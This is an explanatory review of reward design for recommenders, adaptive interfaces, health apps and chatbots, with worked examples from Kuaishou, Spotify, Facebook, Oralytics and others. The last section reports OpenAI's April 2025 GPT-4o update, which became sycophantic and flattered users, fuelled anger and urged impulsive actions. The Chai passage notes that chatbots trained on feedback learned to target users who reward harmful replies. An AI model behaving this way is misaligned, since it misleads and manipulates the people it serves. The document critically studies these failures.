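Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, made the time until the next visit part of the reward on the short-video app Kuaishou. Whenever a user needs more videos, the policy sets eight weights on predicted reactions, including watch time, likes and comments. The app adds up each video's weighted predictions and shows the six videos with the highest totals. Engineers usually choose these weights, but here the policy learns them and can vary them by user and moment.

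If $T_i$ is the gap between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next, the policy tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. The discount applies only between sessions. If it applied to every batch of videos, the eventual return would count for almost nothing at the start of a long session.

To deal with noise, the software divides each gap by a rough prediction of its length. If the predictions are 24 hours for one user and 3 for another, and they return after 12 and 6 hours, their scores are 0.5 and 2. Lower is better, so the second session counts as worse even though that user came back sooner. Cai and colleagues also trained separate policies for heavy and light users, because heavy users return quickly whatever they see and would otherwise dominate the training.

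Cai and colleagues compared the policy with an automated search for good ranking weights. With the policy, app opens rose by 0.450%, daily users by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. These percentages are small, but Cai and colleagues consider a retention gain of 0.01% statistically significant on platforms of this size. The gains grew slowly for 80 days, then rose sharply until day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of the effect.

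The policy was also rewarded for watch time and interactions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding retention. Cai and colleagues added these rewards because one that arrives hours or days later gives the software too little guidance. In a simulation where the software learned only from return times, counting later sessions as well as the next one shortened the average return time from 2.001 to 1.961 days. Adding watch time, interactions and the team's other techniques shortened it to 1.892 days.

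### Google: rewarding an early sign of return

Another way around the delay is to use a surrogate, an early outcome that predicts a later one. For example, medical researchers may use a change in cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease.

Wang and colleagues looked for surrogates in the behaviour of their infrequent users. They trained a model on users' first four weeks of activity to predict who would be a frequent user five months later. Given one user who became frequent and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among users who had started out with similar levels of activity, the figure fell to between 57% and 63%. The most reliable signs were the variety of topics a user consumed and how soon they returned to the home page.

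The team then built each sign into the reward of a working recommender. For variety, they multiplied the ordinary reward $R$ for an item the user consumed:

$$R' = R \cdot e^{\,5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}, \qquad D = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the user's recent consumption that falls in topic $i$. A user who has watched nine cooking videos and nothing else has $D = 0$. If the tenth video is about chess, $D$ rises to about 0.33 and the reward for that video is multiplied by about 5. If it is another cooking video, the reward is unchanged. In the second version, the reward was 11 times larger if the user soon came back to the home page and properly consumed something there.

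Both versions improved measures of how often people visited, and the gains from the home-page reward came mainly from infrequent users. The live tests matter more here than the original correlations, because people who are already growing more interested in a platform may explore more topics without that exploration causing them to return. The home-page signal is also similar to the goal, since it is a return visit measured sooner.

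*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) explains that, in theory, early outcomes can serve as surrogates for long-term ones only if they account for all of a change's long-term effects. Nagging breaks this condition if it raises visits this week but makes people switch notifications off next month. The paper, which uses tests from Netflix, concludes that under fairly reasonable assumptions, running many short tests with surrogates is still better than running a few long ones.

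That conclusion applies to judging changes that people have designed. It doesn't show that a surrogate is safe as a reward, because software that maximises it may raise it in ways that none of the past tests included. The latest advice from industry is cautious even about judging changes. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on a workshop about digital services, recommends checking surrogates against at least a few long-running experiments, for which it says there is "simply no substitute".

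### Spotify: updating the estimate every day

Spotify's approach keeps the long-term goal but doesn't wait for the final result. When choosing which unfamiliar podcasts to show a listener, it scores each one by

$$P(\text{tries it} \mid \text{sees it}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{days listened in the next 60} \mid \text{tries it}]$$

A podcast that 10% of people try and then play on 2 days scores 0.2. One that 5% try and then play on 8 days scores 0.4, so it ranks higher despite getting half as many first plays.

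The second factor is a problem for new podcasts, because nobody has had one for 60 days. Spotify's previous system gave them all the same default value. Zhang and colleagues instead start from what past podcasts achieved and revise the estimate daily as people listen or fail to return. In a simplified form with a single number per podcast, the revised estimate is

$$\frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + n\bar{y}/v}{1/\sigma^2 + n/v}$$

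where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance across past podcasts, $\bar{y}$ is the average that $n$ early listeners point to, and $v$ is the variance between listeners. Suppose past podcasts averaged 5 days with a variance of 4, listeners have a variance of 100, and the early signs for a new podcast point to 8 days. After 25 listeners the estimate is 6.5 days, and after 225 it is 7.7.

The full method tracks all 60 days and how they relate to each other. On Spotify's data, its predictions were fairly accurate after only 10 days. In simulations, using only the second day's listening as the reward worked badly, and so did the full method without what it had learned from past podcasts. Most of the benefit therefore depends on new podcasts behaving like old ones.

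The research version, called an "impatient bandit", also explores. For each podcast, it randomly draws a value that is plausible given the data so far, then picks the podcast with the highest draw, so podcasts whose value is uncertain are sometimes picked. The version that Spotify tested on users did not explore and ranked podcasts by the best current estimate of their value.

The two-month test involved hundreds of millions of users. The number of days people listened to a podcast in the 60 days after it appeared on their screen rose by 7% per appearance, and the number of days they returned to it after the first day of listening rose by more than 10%. First plays fell slightly. For recently released podcasts, the long-term measures rose by more than 50%.

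This is the best evidence here that a system given a long-term reward can find recommendations that one given a short-term reward misses, especially since the comparison system was already designed to increase 60-day listening. But the figures cover only listening that began with a click on one shelf of recommendations. Some of it may have replaced listening to other podcasts, and people weren't asked whether the new ones were better.

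### Habit brings people back too

The news app's retention reward selected B because only satisfaction affected whether readers returned. Suppose the gallery is also habit-forming, so that everyone who opens it becomes 15 percentage points more likely to return, whether or not they enjoyed it. With 4 openings per 100 showings, C now brings back 50.58 readers, compared with 50.42 for B, so the retention reward selects the option that satisfies the fewest people.

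This worry is realistic, since many of the smartphone users Allcott and colleagues studied wanted to limit their use of apps they kept returning to. A long horizon makes the problem worse in one respect, because the software can then earn more reward by creating the habit, as the video app did with poker.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked on a companion chatbot app from Chai Research, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The team trained a small scoring model on users' past conversations. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

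They tried three targets for the scoring model and followed new users for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with having no scoring model.

| What the model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations most helped retention least. Aiming to avoid replies that people rejected kept more users than aiming to prolong the chat, as we would expect if retention reflects satisfaction. Retention therefore seems to contain information about satisfaction that conversation length lacks.

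Irvine and colleagues, however, assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often, and they treated both as signs of success. They didn't measure users' wellbeing. Somebody who enjoys a short chat before bed and somebody who has stopped seeing friends to talk to the chatbot both count as active on day 30, and the second may return more reliably.

The method was also fairly gentle, because the app only chose among replies that the chatbot would have written anyway, and the team didn't retrain the chatbot to maximise the score. Choosing from eight replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, so optimising harder produced more engagement. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot retrained on user feedback learned to identify the users who rewarded harmful replies. A retention reward would similarly favour a companion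 chatbot that finds the users most likely to become dependent on it.

Outside entertainment, return visits can be uninformative or even misleading. People return to some office software because they have to use it. A person who finds a flat through a property app stops using it, so a retention reward would count a successful search as a lost user.

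## Can an interface be rewarded for helping users finish their tasks?

People open a print menu, a log-in page or a tax form to get something done and then leave. On screens like these, a designer can define success, so the reward can be how easily the user achieves it. Logged times are ambiguous and exist only for layouts that people saw, so some researchers reward the software for the time that a model of the user predicts it will save.

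### Predicted time as the reward

Todi and colleagues built such a reward for menus. Between sessions, their software can move or swap items, move or swap whole groups, add or remove a separator line, or leave the menu alone. The reward for a change is

$$r = \sum_i f_i \left(t_i^{\text{before}} - t_i^{\text{after}}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the predicted time to find and select item $i$, and $f_i$ is that item's share of the user's clicks in the last session. Suppose a swap saves 0.5 seconds on "Print", which gets 60% of the clicks, and costs 0.4 seconds on "Save", which gets 30%. The reward is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.18 seconds per selection. A click reward, which ignores effort, would barely register the swap.

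The predicted times depend on how well the user knows the menu. Todi and colleagues borrow a formula from ACT-R, a psychological theory of memory, which gives each item in each position an activation

$$B = \sum_j (T - t_j)^{-0.5}$$

where $T$ is the present time and $t_j$ is the time of the $j$th past selection there. An item that the user picked 1, 4 and 16 time units ago has an activation of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. One picked only once, 16 units ago, has 0.25. Reading an item takes $\delta/(1+B)$, where $\delta$ is the time for an unfamiliar one, so the first takes 0.36$\delta$ and the second 0.8$\delta$.

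People search menus in different ways, so the software runs three models:

- In serial search, the user reads from top to bottom. This favours putting popular items near the top.
- In foraging search, the user reads the first item of each group and skips the group if that item has nothing to do with the target. This favours groups of related items.
- In recall search, the user looks straight at the remembered position, provided the activation there is at least 0.5. This favours leaving things where they are.

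All three add a fixed surprise penalty when the user looks in the expected place and the item isn't there. The user then searches more slowly. A serial searcher who expects "Print" third and finds it sixth reads three items at the familiar pace, incurs the penalty, and then takes $\delta$ to read each of the next three.

The models often disagree about a change, and Todi and colleagues offer three ways to settle it. The average objective takes the mean of the three predictions, the optimistic one takes the best, and the conservative one takes the worst and penalises it further if it is negative. Here are two invented changes, with predicted savings in seconds:

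| | Serial | Foraging | Recall | Average | Optimistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a popular item to the top | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 or worse |
| Tidy up one group | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The interface moves the popular item under the average and optimistic objectives. Under the conservative objective it tidies the group instead, because moving the item is a bigger change and would hurt anyone who has memorised the menu.

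### Searching several changes ahead

A change that looks best today can make better menus harder to reach later, once the user has learned it. The software therefore plans sequences. A menu with 15 items and up to 8 separators allows more than 500 changes at each step, which makes over 60 billion sequences of four. To avoid trying them all, Todi and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. One round goes like this:

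1. Starting from the present menu, follow the most promising changes already in the tree. Each change $j$ scores $\frac{R_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_p}{n_j}}$, where $R_j$ is its total reward so far, $n_j$ is how often the search has tried it, $n_p$ is how often the search has visited the menu before it, and $C$ is a constant.
2. Add one change that the search hasn't tried yet.
3. Simulate a few more random changes after it and let the models predict the savings.
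4. Add the result to the totals of every change along the path.

After 400 rounds, the software makes the change with the highest average reward. The second term of the score works like the exploration bonus in LinUCB, but here the software tests bad changes on a simulated user instead of real shoppers.

Searching ten steps ahead took 39 seconds for 400 rounds, or about 8 seconds with a neural network trained to predict how a simulation would end. In tests on simulated users, the search found a change that lowered predicted selection time in 92.7% of cases. The tests used the same models to make the predictions and score the results, so they are evidence that the search works but not that the menus are good.

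### What happened with 18 people

Todi and colleagues ran a laboratory study in which participants saw a word, such as an animal or a fruit, and had to find it in a menu of 15 items. Each person used a fixed menu, a menu that the software re-sorted by click frequency, and the planned menu. They used two menus of each kind and made 60 selections on each menu.

| Menu | Mean selection time |
|---|---|
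| Planned | 2,162 ms |
| Fixed | 2,283 ms |
| Sorted by click frequency | 2,298 ms |

The planned menu was significantly faster than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. It's striking that sorting by frequency had no significant benefit overall, because it is the obvious design and close to what a click reward would learn.

Frequency sorting was slower than planning for items below the top three positions, averaging 2,799 ms against 2,454 ms. Sorting by clicks ignores where people remember items being and which items belong together, so moving a popular item up always disturbs the rest. Fifteen participants noticed that the sorted menu kept changing, but only two worked out how. One participant described skipping down the list and then having to go back to the top.

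The gain over the fixed menu is real but small. Saving 121 ms per selection adds up to about 12 seconds a day for someone who makes 100 selections. The fixed menu was also a weak baseline, because its items started in random order and participants complained about the grouping. Some of the saving may come from tidying that a competent designer would have done before release. A history of 60 selections is also short, so the study provides little evidence about people who have used the same menu for years, for whom the surprise penalty should matter most.

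### Training against a simulated user

Todi and colleagues had to specify how people search, but in *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) let a simulated user learn to operate the interface by trial and error while the interface learned to help. In their main task, set in virtual reality, the user dresses a game character to match a target. The character has five attributes, such as shoes and glasses, with three options each. A toolbar shows three options at a time, and a "Next" button brings up more.

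The simulated user knows the target and the interface doesn't. It sees only the toolbar, the character so far, the position of the user's hand and the recent clicks, and has to work out which options to offer next. Hiding the goal matters because a real user's goal is hidden too. Both learners receive the same reward:

$$R = -\alpha\,(\text{share of attributes still wrong}) - (1-\alpha)\,(\text{decision time} + \text{movement time}) + \mathbf{1}\{\text{finished}\}$$

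The two times come from existing formulas for how long people take to choose among options and to point at one. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy counts relative to speed.

Training took about 36 hours and used no human data. Twelve people then tried the resulting interface alongside a fixed toolbar and two ordinary prediction programs trained on more than 3,000 logged interactions by six other people.

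| Toolbar | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.19 | 12.6 |
| MARLUI | 4.23 | 12.8 |
| Support vector machine | 4.40 | 12.8 |
| Bayes classifier | 4.12 | 11.8 |

MARLUI cut the number of actions by about a third and matched the programs that had needed real data. But it saved no time, and none of the differences in time was significant. Dividing time by the number of actions shows that each action took longer with MARLUI, at about 3 seconds compared with 2 for the fixed toolbar. Langerak and colleagues suggest that participants had memorized the fixed toolbar's order, whereas they had to read the adaptive one again each time. Neither the simulated user nor the reward accounted for familiarity.

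The frequency menu supports nearly the same conclusion. Todi and colleagues included memory and surprise in the reward and got faster selections. MARLUI's reward omitted both, and users made fewer clicks but took just as long. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but both results suggest that accounting for memory and surprise in the reward helps an interface save users time.

### Facebook's log-in screens

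A company with many users can measure whether people got in instead of predicting it. Apostolopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that Facebook used after a failed log-in. The software either offers to send a recovery code to the user's phone or asks for the password again. Codes usually work, but text messages cost money. The reward is

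$$r = w_u \cdot \text{active} - w_c \cdot \text{cost}$$

where "active" is 1 if the person used the service that day, and "cost" is what the company spent on codes.

This is partly an engagement reward, but a fairly harmless one here, because somebody who has just typed a password wants to get in, and being active that day mostly means that they did. Rewarding the interface for each extra minute they spend inside would be very different.

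For three weeks, the software chose between the two screens at random while the team collected data. The team then trained the learner on that data and tested it on live users for a month. The table shows changes relative to always asking for the password again.

| Policy | Daily activity | Monthly activity | Cost of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer a code | +1.49% | +2.81% | +120% |
| Earlier system (supervised learning) | +1.35% | +2.58% | +81% |
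| Reinforcement learning | +1.50% | +2.55% | +70% |

The learner got about as many people logged in as the earlier system did, while offering codes after 23% of failed log-ins instead of 56%. It reduced offers most for people who log in often and are likely to remember the password on a second try. The number of people who turned off these notifications fell by half, which is the best sign in the data that users preferred the new policy.

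The reward omits the user's effort. Someone who gets in immediately with a code and someone who gets in after four more guesses both count as active, and the guesses cost Facebook nothing. With a high enough $w_c$, the software would make people guess again whenever they were likely to succeed eventually. Subtracting a few cents for each minute of the user's time would be an obvious fix, although somebody would have to choose the price.

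### Charging for interruptions

Researchers at Harvard and their colleagues did put a price on bothering people, in an app called Oralytics that encourages tooth-brushing. Twice a day it decides whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, start from a measure of brushing quality that an electric toothbrush can supply:

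$$Q = \min(\text{seconds brushed} - \text{seconds of excessive pressure},\ 180)$$

The cap keeps the software from encouraging people to brush for too long. The learner is a contextual bandit, so on this measure alone it would see no harm in a prompt that makes people tune out the next ten. Planning ahead would need more data than a small trial supplies. The team therefore subtracted a cost, giving a reward of $Q - C$. When the app sends nothing, $C = 0$. When it sends a prompt,

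$$C = \xi_1 \mathbf{1}\{\bar B > 111 \text{ and } \bar A > 0.5\} + \xi_2 \mathbf{1}\{\bar A > 0.8\}$$

Here $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week and $\bar A$ is the share of occasions on which they got a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent days. The penalty starts at a lower $\bar A$ for good brushers because the team expected them to lose patience sooner.

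Dental and behavioural experts on the team set the thresholds. The team tried many pairs of weights in simulation and planned to use 100 for each, subject to review before the trial. With those weights, a prompt to a good brusher who was prompted on 60% of recent occasions subtracts 100 points from the reward, so it must add 100 seconds of good brushing to be worth sending. At 90% the penalty is 200, which no prompt can offset because $Q$ never exceeds 180. A prompt to a poor brusher at 60% carries no penalty.

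In the simulations, brushing was worst when the reward included no penalty for prompts, whatever the team assumed about how quickly people tire of them. This result was partly built in. The simulated users were based on 13 people who had never received a prompt, so the team had to invent their reactions, and it made them tire at exactly the thresholds used in the penalty. The simulations show that a bandit can learn to avoid a delayed harm if its designers describe the harm correctly, but not that real people lose patience at 50% or 80%.

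The real trial used a reward of the same form, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The trial enrolled 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics for 70 days each. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked what the software had learned by rerunning the trial 500 times in simulations where prompts made no difference in a given situation. Two of the patterns it had learned were unlikely to have appeared by chance. Prompts helped in the evening for people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. They didn't help in the morning for people who were already brushing well, had received more prompts and were using the app. A third pattern looked just as convincing on a graph but could easily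 have appeared by chance.

However, the software was learning from badly timed prompts. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same trial and found that brushing came before the prompt in 47.6% of the half-days that contained both. The app scheduled prompts using the brushing times people gave when they joined, which were often wrong or went out of date. A late prompt interrupts people without any chance of improving the brushing they have just done, and a reward can't fix that if the software can only choose whether to send a prompt and not when.

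A new randomised trial tests predictions of each person's brushing time based on recent days. Among the first 20 people to finish, brushing followed within three hours of the predicted time in 58.8% of cases, against 48.8% for times people had provided themselves. This is early evidence of better timing, but not yet of better brushing or healthier teeth. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes the rewards in such apps as frequently short-term behavioural proxies and treats lasting health benefit as a separate question. It also recommends that researchers report their limits on burden as part of the policy, since a silent user may have given up on the app.

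### When the user model is wrong

A planner looks for the menu that its model scores highest, so it tends to choose menus that the model overrates. The conservative objective gives some protection, provided at least one of the three models is close to how the person really searches. Todi and colleagues say that the approach depends on accurate predictions of both short-term and long-term effects, which exist mainly for pointing, menus and simple layouts. Correcting the model with users' feedback might extend that range.

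A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues use a predictive model as the reward too, but theirs predicts engagement. They calculate the reward as $R = (1-\sigma)G + \sigma I$, where $G$ represents what users in general prefer, $I$ represents what this user prefers, and $\sigma$ is the weight given to the individual user's preferences. Prediction makes the reward available sooner and with fewer resources, but designers still have to decide what to reward.

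A reward for speed also misses some of what users need. A box that asks "Delete this folder?" delays everyone by a second and occasionally saves someone a year's work, but a reward for quick selections would favour removing it. Todi's software can only rearrange items, so it can't remove the box. The risk of such removals is a good reason to keep the list of permitted changes short.

The evidence from human users is also limited. The menu and toolbar studies had 18 and 12 participants, who did artificial tasks in short sessions. Facebook's test was far larger, but it measured activity and cost, not ease of use. A convincing trial would put a planned menu into software that people use for their jobs and follow those users for months, including the weeks after each change.

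### Screens without a task

Browsing has no action like "Print" that marks a task as finished. A news app could be rewarded for quickly showing last night's score to a reader who wants it, but a reader filling half an hour on a train opens the same screen with no task to finish. Even when the goal is clear, users may reach it too rarely for the interface to learn from, as when someone spends three months looking for a flat.

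Applying a task reward anyway can do harm. If the news app penalised time per visit, as a settings page probably should, it would choose option A, the teasing headline, because its readers leave after 20 seconds.

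## Can users' own judgements supply the reward?

A news app can't be rewarded for finished tasks, but its owners can ask readers what they think. Their answers should reflect user utility, the user's own considered judgement, more closely than clicks do. But people rarely answer, and a reinforcement learner needs a reward after every action. Researchers therefore collect a few judgements and train a model on them to supply the reward the rest of the time.

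### Ranking clips of an interface

Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, trained a separate learner for each of 33 computer science students. The software could change the layout and look of two apps, one for online courses and one for planning trips. The study had three stages:

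1. Each student watched pairs of four-second clips, which showed an interface going through several changes, and picked the better one. A sorting algorithm chose the pairs so that it could rank all 64 clips without showing every combination. The students made 8,356 choices, or about 250 each.
2. A small neural network learned each student's preferences from those choices. Its output modified a basic reward, which came from a predictive model of engagement fitted to 25 people using a shopping site. Each student's learner then trained on the modified reward for a million steps.
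3. Each student used an adaptive version of one app and a fixed version of the other, in varying order, and filled in two questionnaires after each.

A standard way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If a user picks A over B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 point higher than B's. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the scores can't show whether the better of two layouts is any good.

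| Average questionnaire score | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 6.90 | 5.93 |
| Engagement (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.18 |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the evidence for the difference in engagement was much weaker. "Engagement" here means answers to questions about attention, usability and appearance, not clicks or time.

The same team had found no significant benefit in an earlier experiment. *A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. The team did not predict that adaptation would help, because surprising users and making them relearn the interface might cancel the gains. In that experiment the feedback came from the experimenter, and every participant got the same model.

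The new study compared the adaptive apps only with fixed ones. No group used an adaptive app without personal feedback, so the results don't show whether the feedback made the difference or whether any adaptation would have had the same effect. The study also didn't test the obvious simpler alternative, a settings page where students could choose the dark theme themselves in a few seconds.

### Do people want the same interface?

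A shared feedback model works well only if people have similar tastes. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tested this on generated interfaces, which are screens that a language model writes on request. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of screens. Any two of them agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time on average, when coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, puts this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

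$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}} \approx 1 - \frac{0.376}{0.5} \approx 0.25$$

Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and only 54–57% for media players, camera screens, log-in screens and pages of terms.

Careless answers would also produce a low alpha, but a follow-up study gives some evidence against that explanation. Peng and colleagues invited all 20 participants to look again at the 106 most evenly split pairs and explain their choices. The 13 who took part kept 92.7% of their original choices. They could see their earlier choices, which encourages consistency, but in their explanations some also kept stressing readability and others polish, across quite different screens. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably real. When a pair splits people 10 to 10, a shared reward model will contradict half of them whichever screen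 it scores higher.

Software can learn one person's taste from fewer than 250 comparisons. Peng and colleagues treat a newcomer as a mixture of earlier users, who all start with equal weight. After each answer, the software multiplies each earlier user's weight by the probability that this user would have given that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there are two earlier users, and the newcomer picks a dark screen that one of them would pick 80% of the time and the other 30%. The first user's weight rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. To compare two new screens, the software looks up similar pairs and adds up the earlier users' choices between them, weighted in this way.

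After eight questions, which take two or three minutes, the method predicted 62.05% of people's choices correctly, compared with 59.80% for the best rival method. But its accuracy was already 61.12% before any questions, so the eight answers added less than one percentage point.

In a live test with 12 new people, the method picked each screen from 16 candidates, and its picks won 60% of their comparisons with other screens. When a language model chose from the same candidates using each person's written description of their tastes, its picks won 51%. The result is promising for such a small test, but nobody tested the method without the eight answers, so the gain may come mostly from what earlier users had in common.

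### Predicting survey answers

With a survey, a company can ask about items people have already read or watched. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, used one to reward a recommender on a large commercial platform. Most of the team worked at Google. Their method has four steps:

1. The platform asks users to rate an item they recently consumed from 1 to 5. About 2% respond, and only one interaction in thousands comes with a rating.
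2. A neural network learns to predict the probability $p$ that a user would give an item a 4 or 5, based on the user's history and the item. Most ratings are high, so a lazy model could call everything satisfying. To prevent this, the team gave low ratings extra weight in training and then corrected the resulting probabilities.
3. The network estimates $p$ for every item that users consumed, whether or not they rated it.
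4. The recommender trains on a reward that combines $p$ with the usual engagement reward $e$:

$$r = \begin{cases} e \cdot p & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the news app, suppose $e$ is reading time and the network predicts perfectly, so $p$ is 20% for the teasing headline A, 80% for the useful article B and 30% for the gallery C. Without the threshold, the rewards per 100 showings are 40 for A, 192 for B and 180 for C. B wins only narrowly, and C would overtake it with 210 if 35% of the gallery's viewers were satisfied. With the threshold, A and C get no reward.

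The live results fit this pattern. Multiplying by $p$ alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. With the threshold, in a test that ran for over a month, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. A separate model estimated both figures, but users' actual ratings also improved, with five-star ratings up 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings down 1.89%.

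These changes are small, partly because the new reward applied only to one component that suggests candidates, while another model still did the final ranking. The changes in likes (up 0.53%), dislikes (down 1.11%) and dismissals (down 3.03%) are more convincing, because the satisfaction model hadn't trained on any of these signals. This is some of the best evidence that a reward based on users' answers can improve a real system.

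Christakopoulou and colleagues also analysed more than two million rated interactions and found that people who finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently. The survey therefore contains information that viewing time lacks.

Asking users can also reveal a difference much faster than measuring retention. In the news app, 80% of users who click B are satisfied, against 20% of those who click A, so about a dozen answers on each would probably be enough to tell them apart. At a 2% response rate, that takes about 600 clicks on each, or 10,000 showings of B and 6,000 of A. Detecting the difference in next-day returns took about 100,000 showings of each.

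### Who answers the survey?

That calculation assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied readers are equally likely to respond. But *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that response rates were higher where ratings were higher on the platform it studied.

Suppose 1,000 users liked a video and 1,000 didn't, and that 3% of the first group and 1% of the second respond to a survey about it. The survey gets 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so satisfaction looks like 75% when it is really 50%.

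The remedy is again inverse propensity weighting, which also corrects clicks for position. A second part of the network predicts each user's chance of responding, and each rating's weight is one divided by that chance. In the example, the good ratings count as 30/0.03 = 1,000 and the bad ones as 10/0.01 = 1,000, which restores the true split. The team capped the weights so that a few unlikely responses would not dominate.

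In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among groups of users who rarely answer surveys and rose slightly in the group that answers most often, a pattern the correction should produce.

But the network predicts responses from data about the user, the item and the situation. If two similar users watch the same video and only the one who enjoyed it responds, the data doesn't show that difference in enjoyment, so the weights can't correct for it. The survey also covers only items people recently consumed, so it misses anyone who has given up on the platform. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the extreme scarcity of answers as the main concern of research in this area.

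### Working out what each user's signals mean

Some people press "like" on everything their friends post, and others do it twice a year. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, let the software infer what each user's reactions mean, so that engineers don't have to assign the same weights for everybody. Interaction-grounded learning means learning from reactions when the true reward is never visible. It works like this:

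1. A model learns to guess which item $a$ the user saw, given the user $x$ and their reaction $y$.
2. If the reaction more than doubles the probability of that item, so that $P(a \mid x, y) > 2P(a \mid x)$, the software concludes that the user cared about it one way or the other. Any other reaction earns 0.
3. A reaction that passes this test earns a negative reward if it includes a known bad sign, such as a dislike. Otherwise it earns 1.
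4. An ordinary contextual bandit trains on these rewards.

Suppose an app shows a user four articles equally often, each 25% of the time. If the gardening article accounts for 70% of her saves, saving it earns a reward of 1. If she scrolls past all four about equally often, scrolling past earns 0.

The factor of two comes from an assumption that users are indifferent to more than half of what they would see if the app chose at random. If a reaction means indifference, then

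$$P(a \mid x, y) = \frac{P(\text{indifferent} \mid a, x)\, P(a \mid x)}{P(\text{indifferent} \mid x)} < \frac{P(a \mid x)}{1/2} = 2P(a \mid x)$$

so a reaction that more than doubles the probability must mean something else.

Maghakian and colleagues tested the method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. It got more clicks and likes and fewer dislikes than a bandit rewarded for clicks. Compared with a reward that engineers had designed by hand, it showed no clear difference on any of these measures. The method is useful because it spares engineers that work, but it doesn't improve results for users. The known bad sign was essential. A version without one raised dislikes by about a third, because a dislike also reveals a lot about which item the user saw.

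In a simulation of Facebook news, the method served readers of five news outlets about equally well, whereas rewarding comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of three. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to construct the simulated readers' satisfaction from public reaction counts.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later proved that algorithms for this setting can approach the performance of the best available policy. Any such guarantee depends on how users' reactions relate to their satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues assume that a given user expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction in the same way for all content.

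Clickbait and autoplay break that assumption. Suppose every visit to A in the news app lasts 20 seconds, every visit to B lasts 40 seconds and every visit to C lasts 150 seconds. The length of a visit then identifies the item the reader opened, so every click passes the test and earns a reward of 1. The software is then counting clicks again, and it chooses A.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

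Even users' direct, honest answers are a proxy, and optimising for them can go wrong. OpenAI described the best-documented case, an update to GPT-4o (then a main model behind ChatGPT), in two public accounts.

OpenAI trains such models by having them write responses to prompts, scoring the responses with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company had good reason to use it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

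OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

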